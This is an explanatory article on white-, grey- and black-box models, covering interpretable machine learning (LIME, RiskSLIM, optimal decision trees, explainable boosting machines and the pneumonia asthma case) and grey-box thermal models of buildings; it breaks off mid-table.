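# White-box and grey-box machine learning: models with readable parts and real-world parameters, and LIME's local explanations

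## What do white-box, grey-box and black-box mean?

In science and engineering, a model is a mathematical rule that predicts something people want to know from something they can measure. White-box, grey-box and black-box are informal labels for how much people know about the steps between the measurement and the prediction. Engineers use the labels to record whether a model came from physical theory, measured data, or both. In machine learning, the labels usually describe whether a person can read the finished model, so the same model can be white-box in one field but not in the other.

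Other methods leave an unreadable model as it is and explain its predictions afterwards. One of these is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It lists the few words, image patches or symptoms that counted most in a particular prediction.

### Models, parameters and training

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a function of an input and a set of parameters, which are numbers that stay fixed while the model makes predictions. The parameters have to be set beforehand, and setting them from data is called training, or fitting. By this definition, Newton's law of gravitation and a neural network are both models, and the paper argues that they differ mostly in size.

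The simplest trained model in common use is linear regression, which fits the best straight line to a set of data points. Google's teaching module *Linear regression* uses it to predict a car's fuel efficiency from how heavy it is. The formula for miles per gallon is 34 − 4.6*x*, where *x* is how many thousands of pounds the car weighs. The two parameters are 34 and −4.6. A multiplier like −4.6 is usually called a "weight", which is unrelated to the weight of the car. For a 2,370-pound car, the formula gives 23.1. The car actually gets 24, so the error is 0.9, and squaring it gives a loss of 0.81. A loss is any score of how wrong a prediction is, and training means adjusting the parameters until the average loss over many known examples is as low as the computer can get it.

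A low loss on the examples used to fit a model proves little by itself, because a flexible enough model can match almost anything. The control theorist Lennart Ljung argued in *Perspectives on System Identification* (2008) that the real test is how well the model matches data that wasn't used to fit it.

Each layer of a neural network takes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results to the next layer. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) compares such a network with a linear regression on records from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. The regression predicts a student's mathematics grade as 10.46 + 0.77*x*, where *x* is how far the student's grade in Portuguese lies above the average. Its mean squared error on new students was 16.0. A three-layer network had an error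 of 8.9, but it also used every other recorded attribute, so the comparison is hardly fair to the regression. The coefficient 0.77 means that one extra point in Portuguese goes with about three-quarters of a point more in mathematics. A single weight in the network can't be interpreted this way, because a high value might raise the prediction, lower it or do nothing, depending on all the other weights.

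### Two meanings of "white-box"

De Coninck, Magnusson and colleagues (2016), in *Toolbox for development and validation of grey-box building models*, give the strict engineering definitions. A white-box model rests on prior physical knowledge alone. The modeller takes the equations from theory and looks up or calculates every number in them. Most building simulation software, such as EnergyPlus and TRNSYS, is white-box. A black-box model has a general-purpose structure, and its numbers all come from measurements. A grey-box model takes its structure partly from theory and the rest from data. Fitting even one parameter of a white-box model to measurements makes it grey, however simple the model is.

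The same equations can form a white-box or a grey-box model, depending on where their parameter values come from. A formula for heat leaking through a wall is white-box if the wall's thermal resistance comes from a materials handbook and grey-box if it comes from a week of thermometer readings.

Machine learning researchers care less about this history. In the papers that Lipton discussed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a black box is a model whose workings people can't understand, and its opposite is a transparent or understandable model. In *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, Boos, Mälzer and colleagues (2025) write that engineers are moving towards this usage too as neural networks spread.

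A model can be white-box in one sense and black-box in the other. The grades formula is a black box by the older engineering rule because no theory of schooling yields the number 0.77, and Boos and colleagues list linear regression among the traditional black-box models. Yet the formula is about as readable as a model can be. The reverse is true of the finite element method. To find out how a girder bends, an engineer divides it into thousands of small pieces and has a computer solve the equations of elasticity for all of them together. The model is white-box to an engineer because the equations come from physics and the material constants can come from a handbook, but no person could follow the computation.

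Boos and colleagues propose placing models on two axes. One runs from simple to complex, the other from models built mainly from theory to models fitted mainly to data. Hooke's law, by which a spring's force grows in proportion to its stretch, is simple and theoretical, so they call it "true white-box". The finite element method is theoretical but complex, so they call it "human-grey". A decision tree, which sorts cases by yes-or-no questions learned from data, is "data-grey", and a deep neural network is the true black box.

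The map separates cases that the old terms combine, but it has problems. Its authors also infer interpretability from the theory-to-data axis, which brings back some of the confusion they set out to remove. They treat explainable-AI methods as a way to move a deep network from true black to data-grey. That seems fair for methods that change the network's design, but LIME leaves every parameter unchanged. "Data-grey" also conflicts with the engineers' use of "grey", which implies some theory, because a decision tree counts as data-grey but needs no theory. And they count fitting as a normal step in building a white-box model, while De Coninck and colleagues would already call the result grey.

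It is simpler to keep "white-box" for its strict engineering sense and to call a learned model "readable" when a person can inspect and follow its whole computation. Readable models are also commonly called "inherently interpretable" or "glass-box".

### Ljung's shades of grey

The term "grey-box" covers a wide range of models between white and black. In 2007 Ljung, in *Some Aspects on Nonlinear System Identification*, divided them into light grey and dark grey. A year later he had a fuller palette of shades, which he credits Ulla Salaneck with inventing. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, extended the palette at the dark end.

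| Shade | What the modeller starts with | What comes from data |
|---|---|---|
| Snow-white | Complete physical equations and known constants | Nothing |
| Off-white | Complete physical equations | Physical constants nobody could look up or measure separately |
| Smoke-grey | Rough physical reasoning | The coefficients of a simple relation |
| Steel-grey | The assumption that the system is nearly linear around each operating point | One or more local linear models |
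| Slate-grey | A chain of blocks, some linear with memory, some fixed curves | The contents of the blocks |
| Black | A flexible general-purpose function, such as a neural network | All the parameters |
| Pit-black | The assumption that similar situations have similar outcomes | Each prediction, as an average of nearby past observations |

Ljung gives a statistical reason for using physical knowledge even though a black-box model can approximate nearly anything. A model's expected squared error is the sum of a squared bias, which arises because the chosen family of models may contain nothing close to the truth, and a variance, which arises because the fit picks up accidents of the particular data set. A more flexible family lowers the bias and raises the variance, while more data lowers the variance. Physical knowledge lets the modeller discard most of a flexible family and keep the part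 near the truth, which lowers the variance with little increase in bias.

Sometimes a little physics is enough. Ljung's example is an immersion heater in a tank of water, with voltage as the input and temperature as the output. A linear model from voltage to temperature fails because electrical power heats the water, and power is proportional to the square of the voltage. A linear model that takes the squared voltage as its input has a good chance of working. Ljung's rule is that smoke-grey modelling should need only high-school physics and no more than ten minutes.

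In the paler grey-box models, physical parameters can be hard to estimate correctly. Schoukens and Ljung give the example of an electric motor whose behaviour depends on its internal resistance, friction, moment of inertia and magnetic field. In the equations that link the applied voltage to the shaft's motion, those constants appear only in combination, as two lumped coefficients. Data on voltage and motion can determine the two coefficients but can never separate the constants inside them. The constants are therefore not identifiable, meaning that the available data could not single out one value for each. Schoukens and Ljung also warn that mistakes in the physical equations can corrupt the estimates of physical parameters. Statisticians call it model discrepancy when a theory's equations differ systematically from the real process even at the best parameter values.

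Some models fit more than one shade in the palette. A slate-grey chain that ends in a nonlinear block may describe a real machine with a nonlinear sensor, and then Ljung would call it smoke-grey. With enough parallel branches, the same chain can imitate a very wide class of systems without any block having a physical meaning, so it is effectively black.

### Three kinds of readability

"Readable" needs some unpacking too. Lipton distinguishes three properties that people run together when they call a model transparent.

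Simulatability is the strictest. It requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. The car formula passes easily. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, but the type of model doesn't determine whether it passes. Lipton points out that a linear model with a huge number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A tree can also be enormous while the path of any single case through it stays short, so someone could check individual predictions by hand without understanding the whole tree.

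Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs isn't decomposable. Parts that make sense can still mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated.

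Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

Later authors use these terms differently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, nest them, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the path from input to output can be inspected, which leaves out training. The nesting fails under Lipton's definitions. Anyone can simulate a five-line list of rules found by trial-and-error search, but there may be no proof about what the search would find next time.

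A model can have all three properties and still have nothing to do with the world. As Gambhir and colleagues observe, Newton's law is just as readable with the gravitational constant set to 1 as with its measured value. They keep "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to scientific knowledge. (Many other authors use "explainability" for explanations made after training, so the word needs watching.)

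Freiesleben and colleagues make a related distinction, calling a model elementwise representational when every variable, relation and parameter in it stands for something in the phenomenon. The grades formula qualifies because 0.77 represents the strength of an association among students, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91 if the assumptions of linear regression hold. The individual weights of an ordinary neural network don't represent anything. The standard for a physical parameter is higher than for 0.77, because a physical parameter must stand for a quantity in the world and have a unit, as a wall's thermal resistance does in kelvins per watt.

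### Explanations made after training

The alternative to a readable model is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Lipton's examples include captions that a second model writes, pictures of what a network responds to, and lists of similar past cases. Post-hoc explanations are attractive because they leave the opaque model and its accuracy unchanged, though how much accuracy a readable model would give up is disputed. Lipton warns that people may end up optimising explanations to sound plausible.

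LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method treats any model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so it also works on models that people can read. LIME divides one input into an interpretable representation, which consists of pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or image patches. It then removes pieces at random, records how the prediction changes, and fits a small weighted sum to the results. This weighted sum is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one. Its fidelity is how closely it matches the original model, in this case only near the one input. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

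The weights look a lot like regression coefficients, but they describe the model rather than influenza. If the model outputs a probability, a weight of 0.1 on a word means that the word's presence adds roughly 0.1 to the predicted probability for this text. The weights will be different for another text.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The weight on "Posting" may accurately describe what the classifier does, but it is worthless as information about atheism. A wall's thermal resistance is a property of the wall, so two engineers with different models should arrive at about the same figure.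 But LIME's weights can change completely when the classifier is replaced, even if nothing in the world has changed.

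## How do models made of readable parts work?

LIME fits a small sum to imitate a model that nobody can follow. A readable model makes its predictions with a sum, a short list of rules or a set of curves, so the model is its own explanation. The hard part is training it. A computer can fit a regression or a neural network by adjusting the weights in small steps until the loss stops falling, but it can't use those steps to impose limits such as "five questions at most" or "whole-number points only". For decades, people mostly built such models piece by piece or rounded the numbers in a more precise one. Some newer methods search for the best small model directly and can prove that they have found it.

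### Scores that add up by hand

Doctors can estimate a patient's risk of stroke with the CHADS₂ score. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or near-stroke. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 means 18.2%. A panel of experts chose the variables and points. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) presented RiskSLIM, a method that learns such a score from data.

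RiskSLIM looks for the points that minimise

average logistic loss + *C*₀ × (number of variables with non-zero points),

where every variable's points must be a whole number in a small range such as −5 to 5. The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a patient has a seizure, a forecast of 90% costs 0.11 and a forecast of 10% costs 2.30. A low average loss tends to go with good calibration, which means that about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event. *C*₀ is the price of a variable, which earns its place only if it lowers the average loss by more than that.

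The points add up to a total, *s*, measured in log-odds. If the probability of an event is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50%, and negative log-odds mean a lower probability. To convert *s* into a risk, the user computes 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)) or, more likely, looks up the risk in a printed table.

With unrestricted weights, the logistic loss is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill from any starting point leads to the bottom. Requiring whole-number points leaves only isolated positions on the bowl, with no slope to follow between them, and the best position may not be the one nearest the bottom. Ten variables with 11 possible point values each allow about 26 billion combinations. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

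The usual shortcut is to fit an ordinary regression and round its weights to whole numbers. Every weight between −0.5 and 0.5 then becomes zero. When Ustun and Rudin tried this on records of telemarketing calls, it removed every variable, so the score gave all customers the same 11.9% chance of opening an account. Many practitioners therefore scale up the weights before rounding, so that the largest becomes 5. This keeps more variables but also multiplies the log-odds, which pushes the predicted risks towards 0% and 100%.

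The damage is easy to miss because a common measure of accuracy, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), doesn't reflect it. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random case that had the outcome than to a random case that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On records of 22,530 released prisoners, the stretched and rounded score had an AUC of 0.692 for predicting new arrests, compared with 0.699 for RiskSLIM. But the rounded score's predicted risks were off by 24 percentage points on average, while RiskSLIM's were off by 2.4.

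RiskSLIM uses bounds to avoid checking every combination. The loss is shaped like a bowl, and a flat plane that touches a bowl at one point lies on or below it everywhere. The algorithm approximates the loss with a collection of such planes, which are easy to compute with, and adds more as it runs. It also divides the possible points into regions. For each region, it drops the whole-number rule and calculates the objective's lowest possible value there. If that value is no better than the best whole-number score found so far, the algorithm discards the region. The optimality gap is the distance between the best score so far and the lowest remaining bound, and a gap of zero proves that no allowed score fits the training data better. With 20 minutes for each of six public data sets, the gap reached zero on two and fell below 10% on three more. On the sixth, a set of spam e-mails, it was 27.8%.

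Doctors now use a score that came from this method. Patients with brain injuries may have seizures that show only on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Ustun, Rudin and their medical collaborators had 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals, with 87 variables for each, and 12.5% of the patients had a seizure in the next 24 hours. The team allowed six variables at most and required the sign of each to agree with medical knowledge. The result was 2HELPS2B:

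| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any of the standard EEG patterns at more than 2 cycles per second | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| Periodic discharges on one side or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 |
| Fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A score of 0 means a risk below 5%, and scores of 1 to 5 mean 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The formula gives these figures after subtracting 3 from the score. The AUC was 0.819.

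The proof of optimality helps separate the effect of a model's restrictions from the failings of the method that fits it. The doctors later asked for a version with four variables and a long list of other restrictions, and RiskSLIM found one with an AUC of 0.801. An unrestricted regression with 29 variables reached 0.844, so the restrictions lowered the AUC by about 0.04. Six methods based on rounding reached about 0.75 at best, and anyone who had tried only those would probably have blamed the restrictions for the whole difference.

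Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, set out to validate the score on an independent group of patients. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Scoring system predicts seizure risk in hospitalized patients* (2020) reported that the score predicted seizures accurately in this large multinational study. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied it to 670 routine EEGs from a Taiwanese hospital. Routine EEGs mostly last 20 to 30 minutes. Seizures followed within a day in 26 of the 218 cases with a score of 1, or 12%, the same rate as in the original table. All the cases with a score of 4 or more had seizures too, but there were only five.

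### Trees and rule lists that come with a proof

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that applies gives the prediction. CORELS, an algorithm by Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, found one such list in data on whether defendants in the United States reoffended within two years. The list predicts "yes" for men aged 18 to 20, then for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three priors, and "no" for everybody else. A decision tree is similar, but its conditions branch, and each case follows the branches to a leaf that gives the prediction.

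The standard way to train a tree, which dates from the 1980s, is greedy. The algorithm picks the question that best separates the outcomes at that step, splits the data, and repeats the process in each part, without revisiting earlier choices. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. Neither switch alone helps predict whether the lamp is on, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing either, even though the two together predict it perfectly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a classic test problem on which the greedy algorithm CART grew a tree with 16 leaves, while an optimal tree had 9.

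The 9-leaf tree came from GOSDT, an algorithm that Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced. In its basic form it minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × (number of leaves).

With λ at 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct more than 1% of the cases to be worth adding. CORELS penalizes extra rules in much the same way.

GOSDT starts by turning every numerical variable into yes-or-no questions, with one cut-off between each pair of neighbouring values. It then sets an upper and a lower bound on the best score that any tree could get. The upper bound is the score of the simplest tree, a single leaf that predicts the more common outcome. The lower bound comes from errors that no tree can avoid. If three patients have identical answers to every question and only one of them died, any tree will be wrong about at least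 one of the three.

Next, the algorithm tries each question and treats the two resulting groups as smaller problems, each with its own bounds. Adding the bounds of the two groups gives the bounds for the split that produced them. The upper bound falls as the algorithm finds better trees, and the lower bound rises as it works through the smaller problems. Once the two bounds are equal, the best tree found so far is optimal.

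The algorithm saves most of its work by ruling out trees without building them. In an invented case with 100 patients and λ at 0.02, the best tree so far has three leaves and makes 8 errors, so it scores 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14. A half-built tree also has three leaves, two of which are final and already contain 9 errors. Even if further questions sorted the patients in the third leaf perfectly, the score would be at least 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15. The algorithm can therefore drop this tree and every larger tree that would grow from it, possibly millions.

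GOSDT also avoids solving the same problem twice. Asking "male?" and then "over 50?" leads to the same group of patients as asking in the opposite order, and the best way to subdivide a group depends only on who is in it. GOSDT therefore indexes each problem by the cases it contains. This helps most with numerical variables, because neighbouring cut-offs produce nearly the same groups.

The proof shows only that no other tree does better on these training cases, with this λ and these questions. Lin and colleagues use learning theory to argue that the tree should also do well on new cases, since a small tree can fit few chance patterns in the data. They report that the method easily handles tens of thousands of cases but works best with a small or medium number of variables. A year later, *Interpretable Machine Learning* put the practical range for optimal trees at thousands of cases and tens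 of yes-or-no variables, for a run of about ten minutes.

Some earlier methods saved time by never placing a cut-off between two neighbouring cases with the same outcome, but Lin and colleagues constructed a data set on which this lowers the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) instead uses a more complex model, trained beforehand, to guess where to search. On data about reoffending and credit, the resulting trees did about as well on new cases as those from a commercial optimal-tree program, and the algorithm found them faster. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the guesses may rule out the best tree and any proof covers only the trees that remain.

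*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* included this faster version in its 2026 comparison of readable models. It found no stable ranking among seven methods, including greedy and optimal trees, on 79 yes-or-no prediction problems, and methods that optimise directly for small size took much longer to train. The main reasons to use an optimal tree are therefore that it is short and is known to be the best tree of its kind, though it may not predict better than other models.

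### Curves that add up

Trees handle combinations of conditions well but turn gradual changes into steps. Additive models have the opposite strength. They give each variable a curve of its own and add the heights of the curves:

log-odds = baseline + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

If every curve is a straight line, the model is logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. A generalised additive model, or GAM, allows other shapes. These are needed for a measure like body temperature, because very low and very high temperatures are both bad signs in a patient with pneumonia, and a straight line can't rise at both ends. Because the contributions are added together, a reader can study one curve without thinking about the rest.

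In an invented example, the baseline is −3 and a patient's age adds 1.2. A high level of urea in the blood, often a sign of kidney trouble, adds 0.6, and a history of asthma subtracts 0.4. The total log-odds are −1.6, which corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + *e*^1.6), or about 17%. Without the asthma term, the total would be −1.2 and the risk about 23%, so the term lowers this patient's risk by about 6 percentage points. For a patient whose log-odds were 0 before the asthma term, it would lower the risk by 10 points, from 50% to 40%.

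Statisticians have traditionally drawn the curves with splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, builds them out of very small decision trees instead, by a procedure known as cyclic boosting:

1. All the curves start flat, so every patient gets the baseline risk.
2. The computer takes one variable, say age, and fits a tiny tree to the errors that remain, using age alone. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve.
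3. It does the same for the next variable, with the errors as they now stand, and so on through the list.
4. It then returns to age and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times.

At the end, the computer adds up all the age trees. Their sum depends only on age, so thousands of trees form one curve with many small steps. The computer adds only a small fraction of each tree's prediction so that a shared pattern isn't attributed entirely to the variable whose turn came first.

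A sum of separate curves can't represent an effect that depends on two variables jointly. After fitting the single curves, the procedure therefore ranks all pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error each pair could remove, and adds the best few. Each pair becomes a coloured map with one variable along each side, which is still fairly easy to read. Researchers call the result a GA²M, and the EBM is its best-known implementation. In the 2026 comparison, EBMs and a method that searches for equations were at or near the top across the 137 problems where the task was to predict a number.

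### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project and revisit its data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the project chose logistic regression for use on patients.

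The reason was a rule that a different, readable system had learned from the same data. Under this rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered their risk.

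The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma variable, but they worried about patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment, a network might have recommended sending them home too, and nobody would have noticed.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on one of the project's data sets. The data set covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% died, and had 46 variables, from age to blood tests and X-ray findings. They fitted the model to 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

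| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The differences on pneumonia are small. Much of the gain over logistic regression seems to come from the shapes of the curves. The logistic regression used age bands and similar ranges drawn up by medical experts, and with the same ranges, the GA²M's AUC fell by about 0.01.

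The pneumonia model has 56 terms, one for each of its 46 variables and ten for pairs of variables, out of 1,035 possible pairs. The asthma term is negative, so the model has learned the old pattern again, but this time anyone looking through the graphs can see it. Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to edit the model. An expert can delete the term, so that it contributes zero for every patient, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. In the invented example above, deleting the term raises the patient's predicted risk from 17% to 23%, while changing it from −0.4 to +0.4 raises the risk to 31%. Either edit would probably make the model look slightly worse on the test data, because the patients with asthma there had received the same intensive care as those in the training data.

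The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The 1990s project had missed both patterns. The curve for heart rate had a gap between 40 and 120, where no patient had a recorded rate, and 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Apparently whoever prepared the data had entered every normal or missing value as 0.

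In a 2017 talk, Caruana concluded that high accuracy on test data is never enough for medical use, and that an expert must first be able to understand and edit the model. The study supports the claim about accuracy, since the test patients shared the flaw in the training data. It is less clear that the model in use must itself be readable. In the 1990s, a set of rules that was less accurate than the networks exposed the problem, so a readable model can be useful just for inspecting the data. However, it may miss patterns that only the more complex model has found.

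A model's size also limits how much of it an expert can check. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study every graph, so Caruana and colleagues sort the terms for one patient at a time. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top six terms were all drugs, mostly for cancer or the side effects of treating it. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than four. This list explains the prediction well enough, but it wouldn't help anyone find a mistake in a term that matters only for other patients.

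### Why a readable curve may not show a cause

The asthma term accurately describes an association in the data. Among patients who received the usual care, those with asthma died less often than the other variables would predict. But the hospital needed to know what would happen to patients with asthma if it sent them home. The records contained little evidence about this because hospitals had sent so few such patients home. An expert can see that the term has the wrong sign for this decision, but would need medical judgement or other data to determine the size of the corrected term.

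Even with the simplest models, it is easy to mistake association for cause. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) describe a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. They write that if the coefficient for age is much larger than the one for schooling, the model is predicting that age is "a more important determinant of salary". But the size of a coefficient is a poor measure of importance, because measuring age in months instead of years would make it twelve times smaller without changing the predictions. Nor does a large coefficient show that age determines salary. Older people may earn more because they have more experience or because people with low pay retire early, in which case age itself determines nothing.

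Correlated variables cause a further problem. Urea and creatinine are both waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so their levels tend to rise together. Suppose that patients with high levels of both have log-odds 0.6 above the baseline. A model could give urea +0.6 and creatinine nothing, or give each +0.3, or give urea +0.9 and creatinine −0.3. All three versions make the same predictions for these patients, but the last makes creatinine look protective. The data determine only the sum of the two contributions, much as voltage and motion determined only combinations of the electric motor's constants. Researchers call the collection of models that fit almost equally well the Rashomon set. The split changes the prediction when a patient has only one high level. For example, bleeding in the gut can raise urea while the kidneys are healthy, and such a patient would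 get +0.6, +0.3 or +0.9 depending on an arbitrary choice of split.

Cyclic boosting tends to split the credit between correlated variables because it adjusts each one's curve in every round. That makes the curves steadier, but an even split is no more likely to be the true one. Caruana and colleagues trained their pneumonia model 100 times on random resamples of the patients and drew error bars from the spread. The bars help in judging details such as the age curve's jumps at 67, where the bars are fairly narrow, and at 86, where they are wider. But they show only how a curve varies with the choice of patients. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable and retraining would also change the curves of the variables correlated with it.

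It is therefore safer to repair the asthma problem by deleting the asthma term from the finished model, which leaves the other curves unchanged, than by retraining without the asthma variable. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 variables, and during retraining they could absorb part of the same misleading pattern. The model would then still underestimate the risk for many asthmatic patients, but there would be no asthma graph to reveal the error.

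Experts can also be wrong about which curves need repair. They will notice a term that contradicts what they know, as the asthma term did, but they will probably miss a misleading term that fits their expectations. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump in risk at 67 might reflect retirement and the changes in activity and health insurance that come with it. That explanation is plausible, but they note that the jump could equally come from overfitting or an unrecorded variable.

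## How can a model's parameters stand for real-world quantities?

The physical parameters of a grey-box model get their meaning and units from theory before the model is fitted, unlike the curves in the pneumonia model. But fitting produces a value for each parameter whether or not that meaning holds, so much of the work is determining when the value can be trusted.

### A room with two unknown constants

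The simplest useful model of a heated room is

*C* d*T*/d*t* = (*T*ₐ − *T*)/*R* + *P*

Here *T* is the indoor temperature, *T*ₐ is the outdoor temperature and *P* is the heater's power in kilowatts. The heat capacity *C* is the energy needed to warm the room by one degree. The thermal resistance *R* is the temperature difference that drives one kilowatt of heat out through the walls. The left side is the rate at which the room stores heat. The right side is the heat coming in through the walls, which is negative in winter, plus the heat from the heater.

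Suppose *R* is 5 °C/kW and *C* is 4 kWh/°C. If a 2 kW heater runs for several days, the room settles 10 °C above the outdoor temperature, because at that difference the walls lose 2 kW. If the heater then stops, the difference shrinks to 37%, or 3.7 °C, in *R* × *C* = 20 hours, which engineers call the room's time constant.

In practice, an engineer has readings at intervals, say every hour. If the outdoor temperature and the heater power stay constant within each hour, the equation has an exact solution from one reading to the next:

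*T*(next) = *aT* + (1 − *a*)*T*ₐ + *bP*, where *a* = *e*^(−1/*RC*) and *b* = *R*(1 − *a*)

For this room, *a* is 0.951 and *b* is 0.244. A computer can estimate both by linear regression, and the engineer can then calculate *R* and *C* from them. *R* is *b*/(1 − *a*), or 0.244/0.049, which is about 5.0. *C* is −1/(*R* ln *a*), which is about 4.0.

A black-box regression would fit a free coefficient to each of *T*, *T*ₐ and *P*. In the heat equation, the first two coefficients must add up to 1, because an unheated room at the outdoor temperature stays at that temperature. If a free regression on plentiful data gives a clearly different sum, something is probably missing from the equation.

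A small error in *a* causes a large error in *R*. If the regression gave 0.961 instead of 0.951, with *b* unchanged, the estimate of *R* would be 6.3, but *C* would still be 4.0. *C* barely changes because an hour is short compared with the time this room takes to warm up fully, so the warming in the first hour after the heater comes on depends almost entirely on *C*.

Engineers still use this model. *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes it as one of the two most common models of its kind. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) fits a version that includes a term for sunshine to three months of simulated temperatures, so that a heating controller can use it to plan ahead.

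### Fitting, checking and extending

There are two standard ways to choose the constants. Least squares minimises the sum of the squared errors, as in the car example. Maximum likelihood picks the values under which the actual readings would have been most probable. The two give the same answer when the errors are independent and follow a bell curve of constant width. Maximum likelihood is more flexible because it lets the modeller describe several kinds of error at once.

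Residuals are the differences between the measurements and the fitted model's predictions. If the model has captured everything predictable, the residuals should be white noise, so earlier ones don't help predict later ones. Residuals that rise every sunny afternoon suggest that the equation lacks a term for solar heat. The modeller can add one, refit the model, and test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

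Bacher and Madsen (2011), in *Identifying suitable models for the heat dynamics of buildings*, turned these steps into a procedure and tried it on FlexHouse, a single-storey, 120-square-metre test building in Denmark. Its outer walls are wood on the outside and plasterboard on the inside, with insulation wool between. The data covered six winter days, with readings every five minutes of indoor and outdoor temperature, sunshine and heater power. A control system switched the electric heaters on and off in a pseudo-random pattern unrelated to the weather.

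Their simplest model adds two terms to the one-room equation. The first is solar heat, which they model as the strength of the sunshine times an effective window area. The second is a random term for heat flows that the equation leaves out. A separate random term covers errors in the temperature readings. An algorithm called a Kalman filter predicts each reading from the earlier ones, calculates how probable the actual reading was, and then uses that reading to correct its estimate of the room's temperature. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities.

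Bacher and Madsen then extended the model one part at a time. In the first round, they tried giving a separate temperature and heat capacity to the heaters, the temperature sensors, the building's outer shell, or the inner walls and furniture. Modeling the heaters separately raised the likelihood most, so they kept that version and tried adding each remaining part in the next round.

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Resistance of the shell (°C/kW) | Total heat capacity (kWh/°C) | Longest time constant (hours) |
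|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room | 6 | 2482.6 | 5.29 | 2.07 | 10.9 |
| Heaters added | 10 | 3911.1 | 5.31 | 1.67 | 8.9 |
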